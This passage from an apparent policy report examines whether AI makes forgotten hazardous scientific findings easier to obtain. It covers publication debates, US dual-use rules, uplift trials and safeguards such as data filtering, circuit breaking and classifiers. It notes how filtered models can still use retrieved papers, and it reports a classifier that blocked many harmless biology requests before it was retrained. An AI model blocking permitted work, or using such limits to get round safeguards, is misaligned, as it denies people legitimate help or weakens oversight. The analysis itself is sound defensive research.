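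*PLOS Pathogens*, a sister journal, then invited four opinions on the decision, and Coyne (2018) introduces the contributors in *Horsepox*. Two of the paper's authors wrote one, and Volker Thiel, the academic editor who had handled the paper at *PLOS ONE*, wrote another. Thomas Inglesby and Kevin Esvelt, who had both called for changes in how journals review such research, each wrote one of the other two. The debate took place nine months after publication, when it could influence only future papers.

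Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, describe their synthetic horsepox virus as the largest virus anyone had assembled. They conclude that synthetic biology could probably be used to make any virus. If so, the most consequential information in the paper was that the project had succeeded, which a redacted version would also have revealed. Redaction protects details, but it cannot hide that something is possible unless the researchers also keep quiet about having done it.

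### A drug-design model turned toward toxicity

Chemists faced a similar choice in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a computer model for designing safe drugs could be used to design toxic molecules instead. They published the episode to warn their field but withheld the molecules the model had proposed, because someone might try to make them. They admitted that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to generate them again.

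In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues list the computational design of more toxic molecules among the capabilities researchers have already explored. Withholding such results today therefore protects less than it did when Urbina and colleagues withheld theirs.

Chemistry's main ethical code is the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which chemists from more than 20 countries drew up in 2015 with the help of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Under the guidelines, chemists should exchange information for peaceful purposes and guard against misuse. The guidelines don't settle what an author should do when those duties conflict, and nobody enforces them.

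### What openness and secrecy each cost

A journal can publish a withheld paper later but cannot undo publication, which is a good reason to pause when nobody is sure how dangerous a result is. Lewis and colleagues add that underestimating a hazard usually does more damage than overestimating it, so uncertainty should make people more careful. But a pause can also do harm. If the new toxin really had resisted every antitoxin, few laboratories could have looked for one that worked until the secrecy ended.

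How much caution is reasonable depends on the worst plausible outcome. Lewis and colleagues think botulinum toxin could at most have become a new weapon of terror, because even past state programmes struggled to cause mass casualties with such toxins. They therefore lean towards at least limited disclosure in that case. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so they would demand much stronger reasons for publishing the mousepox result. Pannu and colleagues similarly distinguish toxins, which affect only the people exposed, from diseases that spread.

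The next step is to estimate how much a paper adds to what is already available. If a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the most hazardous piece is the one hardest to discover. An attacker who already has the others gains the most from it. That piece may be tacit knowledge rather than an experimental result.

The risk of publishing a finding also depends on who the likely attackers are. If the only plausible ones are a few sophisticated states, they can probably work out an easy result themselves, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, the same result may be a step that most of them would never manage alone. Lewis and colleagues conclude that publicising even easily rediscovered information can then be risky. The same problem arises in deciding whether to publicise a neglected finding, because the fact that anybody could have looked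 it up is reassuring only if the people one is worried about would have known to look.

Lewis and colleagues favor arrangements between full openness and full secrecy. One is to check who gets access to particular information, much as Keim proposed. Another is to publish the result without pointing out how someone could misuse it, or to write in terms that only specialists understand. They warn that these methods may stop working as the scientific literature becomes more accessible. A language model that explains jargon on request removes most of the protection that jargon gave.

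### When the warning is the hazard

A public warning can draw attackers' attention to the danger it describes. Lewis and colleagues give two examples. When countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons useful and started its own programme. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to do the same. In a 1999 memo that journalists reportedly recovered from a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them.

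These examples rest on what people said or inferred about motives, and both groups might have become interested anyway. They still suggest that a warning can be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention, particularly when they come late. Fouchier had described his experiment at a conference before the board saw the paper. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By the time the board asked for redactions, newspapers around the world had reported the story. Lewis and colleagues point out that a high-profile dispute over whether to release information also publicises it, shows attackers which approaches worry experts, and rewards scientists who want notoriety or citations.

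Publicizing a dangerous finding adds the most risk when few people know about it. The H5N1 papers were already so well known in 2012 that another critical article would have drawn almost no extra attention to them, but an article that named a forgotten paper and explained why it was dangerous could create most of the risk it warned about. A detailed public rebuttal, the usual academic remedy for a bad paper, is therefore a poor way to deal with a hazardous paper that has been neglected.

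### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 research groups each obtain the same dangerous result. Each group thinks carefully, but has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. It takes only one mistake to make the result public. If the groups decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever several people can each take an action that affects everyone and none of them can stop the others. The decision then falls to the most optimistic group, which is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

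The independence assumption matters because groups that read the same papers and consult the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the chance of publication would be 5 per cent however many groups there were. Real cases lie between independence and complete agreement.

Researchers who stay silent about dangerous findings are also hard to count. Lewis and colleagues mention stories that circulated after the mousepox paper about researchers who got an alarming result and threw out their virus stocks. If the stories are true, those researchers left no record of their results in the literature, and anyone who looked only at published papers would think scientists more reckless than they are.

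A second opinion greatly reduces the risk of a dangerous paper being published. If each group in the example needs an independent reviewer's agreement to publish, and the reviewer also has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a dangerous paper gets through only when both err. The chance of that is 0.25 per cent per group, so the chance that at least one of the 20 publishes falls from 64 per cent to about 5 per cent. The mousepox and botulinum researchers both sought outside advice before publishing, although their advisers were not independent judges with a veto.

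Giving every reviewer a veto would instead block too many harmless papers. If 20 reviewers each had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless paper for a dangerous one, and any of them could block it, they would block 64 per cent of harmless papers. A sensible rule has to stop one careless group from publishing dangerous work without letting one nervous reviewer suppress useful work.

Journals provide such a check only if authors cannot bypass them. Authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal or post it on a preprint server, where AI screening is one proposed safeguard. A neglected finding has no gatekeeper, since anyone who comes across it can post about it. If AI search lets 100 people find a dangerous paper instead of 20, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publicise it, the chance that at least one does so rises from 64 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

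### From an editors' statement to a funding ban

The 1985 directive left American editors without an official category for papers that were not secret but were too dangerous to print. In 2003, editors of major life-science journals tried to address this. In a joint statement, they accepted that some information should not be published because terrorists might use it, but admitted that they could not define or list such information. They also recognised that open publication helps public health and the fight against terrorism, so in practice each journal had to judge each paper individually.

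*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* finds that journal editors have almost always published potentially dangerous virus papers in full. They usually asked for more detail about safety precautions and often added an editorial on the work's scientific value.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" in a 2004 report and identified seven kinds of experiment that deserve special concern. The NSABB later produced guidance on communicating dual-use research at every stage, from the first funding application through seminars to the finished manuscript. Including the earlier stages was sensible, since Fouchier's conference talk shows how much can become public before an editor sees anything. But the guidance applied only to research that somebody had already recognised as dangerous.

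The government's first binding policy came in March 2012, during the H5N1 dispute. It covered research with 15 named agents and toxins (Aftergood, 2012, *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research*). Officials could classify a risky project or end its funding. A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such research, and in October that year the Obama administration suspended funding for some experiments that might make a virus more dangerous. Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens followed in 2017, and a combined policy in 2024.

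Lists of agents are easy to apply but leave obvious gaps. Lewis and colleagues note that it is easy to imagine hazardous work outside both the list of organisms and the list of experiments. Pannu and colleagues add that a list can give a false sense of security, because biologists can now transfer traits between organisms. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded that the dual-use label had failed to make clear which research needed extra scrutiny. They also observed that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents, a serious problem that withholding a paper can do little to prevent.

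The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) examined how to limit the spread of dangerous results while encouraging openness, and called this "a difficult challenge". As instructed, the committee offered findings but no recommendations.

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that broadened the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more harmful. New restrictions were due within months. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

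On 20 July 2026, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the 2024 policy and dropped its list of agents. The new policy bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

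The summary by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, has the same title and calls this "a single, clear standard". Many scientists disagree. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund. A definition based on outcomes covers work that a list omits, but someone has to predict the outcome. The mousepox researchers and both of their review committees had the chance to predict their experiment's result, but did not expect it.

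The rules are still taking effect. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, keeps on hold the projects NIH has already flagged until the agency's own requirements are ready. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned start. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review panels.

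### Papers already in print

The 2026 policy has one paragraph on publication, and it requires very little of journals. If a journal requires authors to declare research that the policy covers, the authors must describe the precautions they took and state whether their institution reviewed the work. Journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. ASPR says the policy is not meant to stop anyone from publishing basic or applied research.

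It covers only proposed and ongoing research. Nobody is assigned to review papers already published, and the main penalty, loss of funding, would not affect a paper whose authors retired decades ago. The sanctions in the 2012 policy, classifying a project or ending its grant, would not remove published journals from libraries either.

The policy would probably not cover a new danger that emerges from old papers either. It bans purely computational research only if the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Someone who used an AI system to combine published results would do no laboratory work and might have no federal grant to lose. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives that group no power over searches of the literature. The policy includes information hazards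 among the possible harms of research but does not define the term.

Reviewing a paper once, before publication, is not enough, because its danger can change. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous over time, for instance when a technique it depends on becomes much cheaper, and they advise judging the likely future hazard as well as the present one. Few editors in 1975 could have judged the future hazard. An editor who approved a paper then because only a handful of specialists could find, read and use it may have been right at the time.

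## Does AI make forgotten hazardous methods easier to obtain?

AI almost certainly makes some forgotten hazardous methods easier to find and understand, but it is less clear how much this helps anyone carry them out. People write much better plans with current language models than without them. But in the largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, novices with a model finished the work no more often than novices with only the internet. None of these studies examined obscure literature separately from well-known material.

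The worry rests on four premises:

1. Some little-read publications would help a person cause serious harm.
2. Their obscurity now protects us.
3. AI removes that obscurity.
4. Lack of knowledge is what stops the people who would misuse them.

The worry depends on all four premises being true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. In practice, each premise is true to some degree, and even a small chance of harm matters if the harm could be very large.

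### Do dangerous papers lie unread?

Dangerous knowledge tends to be famous, which is one reason to doubt the first premise. Newspapers around the world covered the bird flu experiments before either paper appeared. Someone who wants to cause harm can start from well-known material that others have checked and explained, whereas a method that nobody has cited for fifty years may not work.

Scientists stop citing a paper when it no longer helps their own research, so a lack of citations is a poor guide to whether it could help someone with other aims. A method can still work after a better one has replaced it. Even if only one in a million of the 22.4 million papers in Ke and colleagues' Web of Science data were both hazardous and forgotten, there would be about 22. That rate is an illustration, and the true rate is unknown.

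The premise that the literature contains forgotten hazardous methods is hard to prove publicly, because publishing an example would draw attention to it. The lack of public examples also makes the premise hard to refute, so alarming claims that nobody can check deserve caution. A government could ask specialists with security clearance to make a private estimate. The mousepox result is some indirect evidence, since another team thought it was predictable from earlier work. Some forgotten papers probably do contain hazardous methods, but the public record does not show how many.

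### Does obscurity protect anyone?

Obscurity does little to stop a state with trained chemists and biologists, who can read old journals or work out the result themselves. It also hinders defenders, who cannot prepare for a method they have never heard of.

Obscurity makes a hazardous method harder to find, especially when the useful information is spread over several publications, because a searcher has to find every piece and see how they fit together. Suppose a project needs five pieces of information, and the searcher has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each. The searcher then finds all five about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If a better tool raises the chance for each piece to 90 per cent, the chance of finding all five rises to 59 per cent (0.9⁵). That is about 19 times as high, although the chance of finding each piece has less than doubled.

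Assembled information can also reveal something that no single piece does. For instance, a delivery schedule and a staff rota might each be harmless, but together they could show when a building is unguarded. Under US *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

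This rule would not cover most neglected science. It applies only to information that the US government owns, produces or controls, and the order forbids officials to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on how officials apply such rules, adds that secrecy has unavoidable drawbacks, so officials should classify only what they can keep from an adversary. They can hardly keep an adversary from reading journals that libraries have held for decades. Under the order, an agency may reclassify information it has released only if it can reasonably recover it "without bringing undue attention to the information".

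A court considered the compilation argument in 1979, when the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his sources were unclassified. The government argued that it could censor even public information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that would do immediate and irreparable harm.

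In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction. His opinion relied partly on concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, but he also gave weight to the work of compiling the information. Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends.

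The injunction did not last. As MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts, physicists wrote to a senator saying that the information was already in published sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. After another letter appeared in print, the government dropped its case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. The appeals court never decided whether the government may suppress a compilation of public facts.

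Warren was right that assembling public facts takes skill and that the result can be more sensitive than its parts. The outcome also shows that suppressing one compilation is a weak safeguard when other people can make their own. In 1979, making one took physicists or a very determined amateur. A research agent can now do at least some of that work for anyone who asks. Literature-based discovery was an early version of this. In 2001, Swanson and two colleagues used it to mine the literature on viruses for a defensive purpose, and Bekhuis lists that study among Swanson's demonstrations of the method.

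### Can AI systems reach what people have forgotten?

The steps that recovered Pommerenke's comment would also work on a hazardous paper. However, AI systems are worst at finding forgotten papers. In the Spanish-plume study, they missed old and scanned articles most often. A hazardous paper that exists only in print is still about as hard to find as it was in 1990.

Two things weaken this objection. A university login removed much of the problem in that study, and someone looking for a method, unlike someone doing a systematic review, does not need a complete list. If five papers would each serve the purpose, and an agent has an independent 40 per cent chance of finding each one, it will find at least one about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).

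Someone who wants to misuse a method still has to recognise the right paper in a list that may include several wrong ones. Anthropic saw this difficulty when experts and non-experts tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. The model gave over-optimistic plans and some figures that turned out to be guesses. Testers who knew how to challenge it tended to catch the mistakes, while the others carried them forward.

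The same experts called the model a very reliable partner for reviewing literature. Anthropic rates the model's help from 0 to 4, where a 1 is a rudimentary synthesis of the published record, of the kind a junior specialist could produce, and a 4 is rare insights that few experts could provide. A neglected finding does not fit this scale well, because one rater could give it a 1 for being already in print, while another who had never heard of it could give it a 4.

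The third premise is therefore partly true now, and will become truer as publishers digitise old journals and AI agents gain access to them. How much a misuser can obtain also depends on what developers leave out of training data and whom they let use their strongest models.

### Is knowledge what stops people?

The fourth premise is the most disputed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes biological misuse as a chain from an intention and an idea to a physical act. Information helps mainly at the start, because the later steps take equipment, materials and practical skill. According to some estimates the paper cites, only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials.

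To combine their argument with the earlier example, suppose the project needs the same five pieces of information and also a practical skill that one searcher in 100 has. The better tool still makes success 19 times as likely, but the chance rises only from about 0.03 per cent to 0.6 per cent. People can correctly stress either the 19-fold increase or the low final chance, but they will disagree about how worried to be until they know how many people are trying and how bad a success would be.

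Much of the argument depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a paper leaves out. This skill is likely to be harder to recover for older papers, because the author and everyone who learned the method from them may be dead. On this view, AI can retrieve a paper without giving the reader the skill to carry out its method.

In reply, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) divides tacit knowledge into three types. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could put into words but usually doesn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Communal tacit knowledge is shared among people who work together. A language model trained on manuals, forum posts and teaching materials may be able to supply much of the weak type. It can't supply somatic knowledge, but it can tell a beginner what to practise and look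 at a photograph of the result.

Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also arrange skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that simple manual techniques take days with a teacher and weeks without one, whereas learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that critics treat all of these skills as one barrier and so make the easy ones look harder than they are. That criticism is fair, but a forgotten method may well fail in ways that no surviving document explains, and Jia and colleagues agree that diagnosing such failures is hard.

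### What the uplift studies found

Researchers have tried to measure uplift by giving some people a language model and comparing their work with that of people without one. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the studies up to 2024. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues later reported the largest laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology tasks done on a computer. Anthropic has tested experts' written plans, and the results appear in an online summary, *RSP Evaluations*.

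| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student exercise, 2023 | 9–12 students with no scientific training | None | Authors saw potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Internet only | No significant difference in scores for plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Internet only | No significant difference |
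| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work, 2025 | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*, computer work, 2026 | 57 novices, 47 of them with a technical background | No model | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, written plans, 2026 | Expert biologists | No model | Mean score of up to 0.68, against 0.27 |

The first three studies are now mainly of historical interest. The 2023 exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether a search engine would have helped the students just as much. RAND and OpenAI included comparison groups in their studies. In OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points out of ten higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

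Peppin and colleagues reasonably concluded that there was no good evidence of "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with the internet. They also noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in both the RAND and OpenAI studies, and that nobody had tested whether better information led to success in a laboratory. A small study that finds no significant effect does not show that there is none, but the burden of proof was on those who claimed a large one.

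Hong and colleagues then ran the missing test, an eight-week randomized trial in the summer of 2025. People with very little laboratory experience worked on five practical tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose safety classifiers were switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

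Four people with a model completed the three core tasks, and so did five people without one. With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent and 19 per cent. At the rate they observed, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a model raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A small disadvantage is therefore possible, but a threefold gain is unlikely. They did this analysis after the low completion rates were clear, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The group with a model also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

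The trial partly supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without a model mastered a basic technique that specialists usually learn from a mentor, which fits Jia and colleagues' view that such skills are within reach. But hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence, even in a fully equipped laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some skills are easier to show than to describe. Among people with a model, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at the task the researchers examined.

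In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the records of a task that began with planning and ended with manual work. By the original count, 56 participants with access to a model passed the planning step but only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks, they found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41 per cent succeeded.

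In many cases the models had given bad advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and would probably handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a repeat of the trial. How much more is unclear, because a person with a correct plan can still fail at the bench, and some people with bad plans would probably have failed anyway.

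The results for computer-based work are much clearer. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, the estimate of 4.16 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and novices with a model beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Novices with a model also did worse than the models did alone, so they would have done better on those tests by simply trusting the model, though the laboratory trial shows why this is risky.

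### What has changed since 2024

Developers have become more worried in their own assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI executives expected some of the company's next models to reach its high-risk class for biology, and that the company was concerned about uplift to novices. A year later Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is correct, the marginal risk that Peppin and colleagues could not find in 2024 now exists, at least for models without safeguards.

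Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, as a precaution, but concluded that it had not crossed the higher one. Help with a forgotten method would normally count toward the lower threshold, because the method is not new, even if few people know about it.

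These assessments depend heavily on a few people's judgement. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, pointed out that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. Two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it a zero. Anthropic also has reasons both to play down a product's dangers and to advertise its power, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

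AI may replace expert judgement in written plans more easily than the tacit-knowledge argument suggests. Anthropic ran a defensive exercise in which biologists worked with an AI model and with people who specialised in using it. Graders could not reliably distinguish the generalist biologists' plans from those of subject specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The subject specialists still scored slightly higher overall and noticed a trade-off that the model had missed.

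Peppin and colleagues' central point, that information is only one of the things needed to cause harm, has held up better than their overall conclusion. Even good plans tend to contain serious mistakes. In Anthropic's trial of written plans, participants with the newer model still averaged 4.3 critical failures each, compared with 6.6 for those with an earlier model. None of these studies followed a plan from the first question to a physical result. But the claim that language models add nothing to a web search is no longer accurate.

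Novices also may not be the most worrying users. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic was concerned about how people were using Claude for biology, and in all five the users were scientists. Scientists already have much of the tacit knowledge that novices lack, so a forgotten paper could be more useful to them. However, five cases noticed by one company are not a representative sample, and Anthropic's concern does not prove that the scientists meant harm.

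### What nobody has measured

None of these studies separates obscure literature from well-known material. Hong and colleagues gave both groups internet access and set tasks for which ordinary instructions were plentiful, as the popularity of YouTube among participants suggests. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a method that appears in only one untranslated article. Benchmark questions have the same limitation unless they come with a record of how hard each answer is to find.

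A suitable study would compare the two kinds of material directly. Researchers could choose harmless tasks of similar difficulty, some with well-known solutions and some with neglected ones, and randomly give half the participants a research agent. The extra uplift for obscure material would be

(*M*ₒ − *C*ₒ) − (*M*ₖ − *C*ₖ)

where *M* is the success rate with the agent, *C* is the success rate with ordinary search, and the subscripts stand for obscure and known material. If the agent raised success from 60 to 80 per cent on known material and from 10 to 50 per cent on obscure material, the extra uplift would be 20 percentage points. The answer could also be negative, since agents miss so many old papers. Nothing in the study would need to be dangerous, so the researchers could publish all of it.

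The laboratory evidence also does not cover trained people. Hong and colleagues recruited novices, who have the most to learn but are the least able to use an old method. A chemist or biologist with a few years' experience might gain less than a novice from a model in general, but more from a particular forgotten paper.

### Why benefits and harms may not grow equally

Easier search turns up more findings, both useful and harmful, but the two have different effects once found. A possible treatment needs doctors to assess it, patients to volunteer for trials and someone to pay. If Every Cure's software doubled the number of promising drug-disease pairs, patients would not get twice as many treatments, because the same small group of people would still have to test them. The benefit would come mainly from choosing better pairs to test.

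One capable person is enough to misuse a harmful finding. If *n* people try, and each has a small chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly *np*. With 1,000 people and a chance of one in 100,000 each, that is about 1 per cent. A tool that doubles each person's chance raises the total to about 2 per cent, and if it also doubles the number who try, the total rises to about 4 per cent. People who misuse a finding do not have to wait for regulators or reviewers. As search gets easier, the harm could therefore keep rising after the benefit has begun to level off.

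This depends heavily on what "capable" means. A misuser also has to test a method, usually alone, because asking a specialist what went wrong risks exposure. Scientists, by contrast, can share the work of checking a finding among thousands of people. If practical skill is the real limit, *p* will hardly change when search improves, and the harm will level off too.

Some benefits also require very few people. One competent mathematician can check a forgotten proof, and one researcher who reads an old report of lung damage can postpone a drug study. Defenders can also use a neglected finding to prepare for a hazard before anybody exploits it, although developing a vaccine or a new detector takes much longer than running a search.

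## Which safeguards fit findings that are already public?

A journal can retract a published paper, but libraries and readers keep their copies. Safeguards therefore have to make public findings harder to locate or apply for people who might misuse them. AI companies can now do some of this by changing what a model learns and which requests it answers, and online archives can control who searches their collections in bulk.

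Publishing a list of papers to suppress would advertise every paper on it. Keeping the list secret is also difficult, because everyone who has to act on it needs a copy. If 30 organisations hold copies, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the list in any year, the chance of at least one leak within ten years is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

### Leaving material out of training

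Data filtering means removing chosen material from the text that a model learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on filtered or unfiltered versions of the same text. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. It kept every document with fewer than two of these words, and more than 90 per cent passed.
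2. A small classifier, which had learned from examples that experts had labelled, assessed the remaining documents and removed those it judged too close to dangerous subjects.

Filtering the training data with a blocklist and then a classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed words. In the science-heavy text used for the last phase of training, the strict version removed 9.4 per cent of documents and the two-stage version removed 5 per cent, so the classifier kept almost half of the documents the blocklist flagged.

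O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on "proxy" knowledge, meaning harmless facts that people with the dangerous knowledge also tend to know. Without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than guessing, but they matched the unfiltered model on general tests. The filtering also remained effective through 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as other safeguards withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not very much training, so filtering makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

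The team also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology to confuse the model further. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

The most important result for neglected findings came from an "open-book" test. The team had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. It told the model to make them hard for a non-expert without the right abstract but trivial with it. Filtered models answered the questions well when they could read the abstract. Retrieval gives a model the same kind of help, so filtering cannot stop a research agent from using a hazardous paper it has found. Filtering also removes little knowledge of a forgotten paper, because a model barely learns it anyway.

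Filtering training data may still be useful. The open-book test only required models to find an answer in a paragraph, whereas combining several old papers or working out why a method fails takes background knowledge, which filtering removes. The study used only short questions, so it does not show how much a filtered model could help with these tasks.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model with a search tool adds little risk, because a person could use the same tool directly. This is reasonable for well-known facts but less convincing for neglected findings, since the person may not know what to search for or be able to read the results.

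Circuit breaking, another method, covers some of the gap by retraining a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject. Models retrained this way did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best overall protection, although no combination passed every test. The drawback is that virologists need models that can read virology.

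The study's tests of general ability left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the ones the filter was meant to remove. Its finding that filtering did no harm therefore does not cover researchers in those fields, who are the most likely to notice any harm.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has applied the same idea to hacking. Before releasing its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material left in. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model is still far better at hacking than its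 predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 per cent.

There are two likely reasons the effect was so much smaller than in biology. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. The removal probably came too late to affect what K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends on general programming skill, which no company would remove from a coding model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge from a small share of documents, and a hazardous laboratory method fits that description better than hacking does.

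### Refusing and redirecting requests

A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, so the provider can check every request and answer. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect restricted subjects. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. It expected to block many harmless ones, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut redirected biology requests by about 85 per cent in its tests. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, test results and basic biology. It still redirects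 virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research.

The 85 per cent figure measures the drop in redirected requests, not the classifier's error rate. Suppose the first classifier redirected 100 requests, 90 of them wrongly. If the new one lets 85 of those 90 through, 5 of the remaining 15 redirects are mistakes. If 99 of the original 100 were mistakes, the same drop leaves 14 mistakes among the remaining 15. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no number. The useful figure would be the share of harmless biology questions that the classifier redirects. Outside experts could estimate it by labelling a random sample of real questions.

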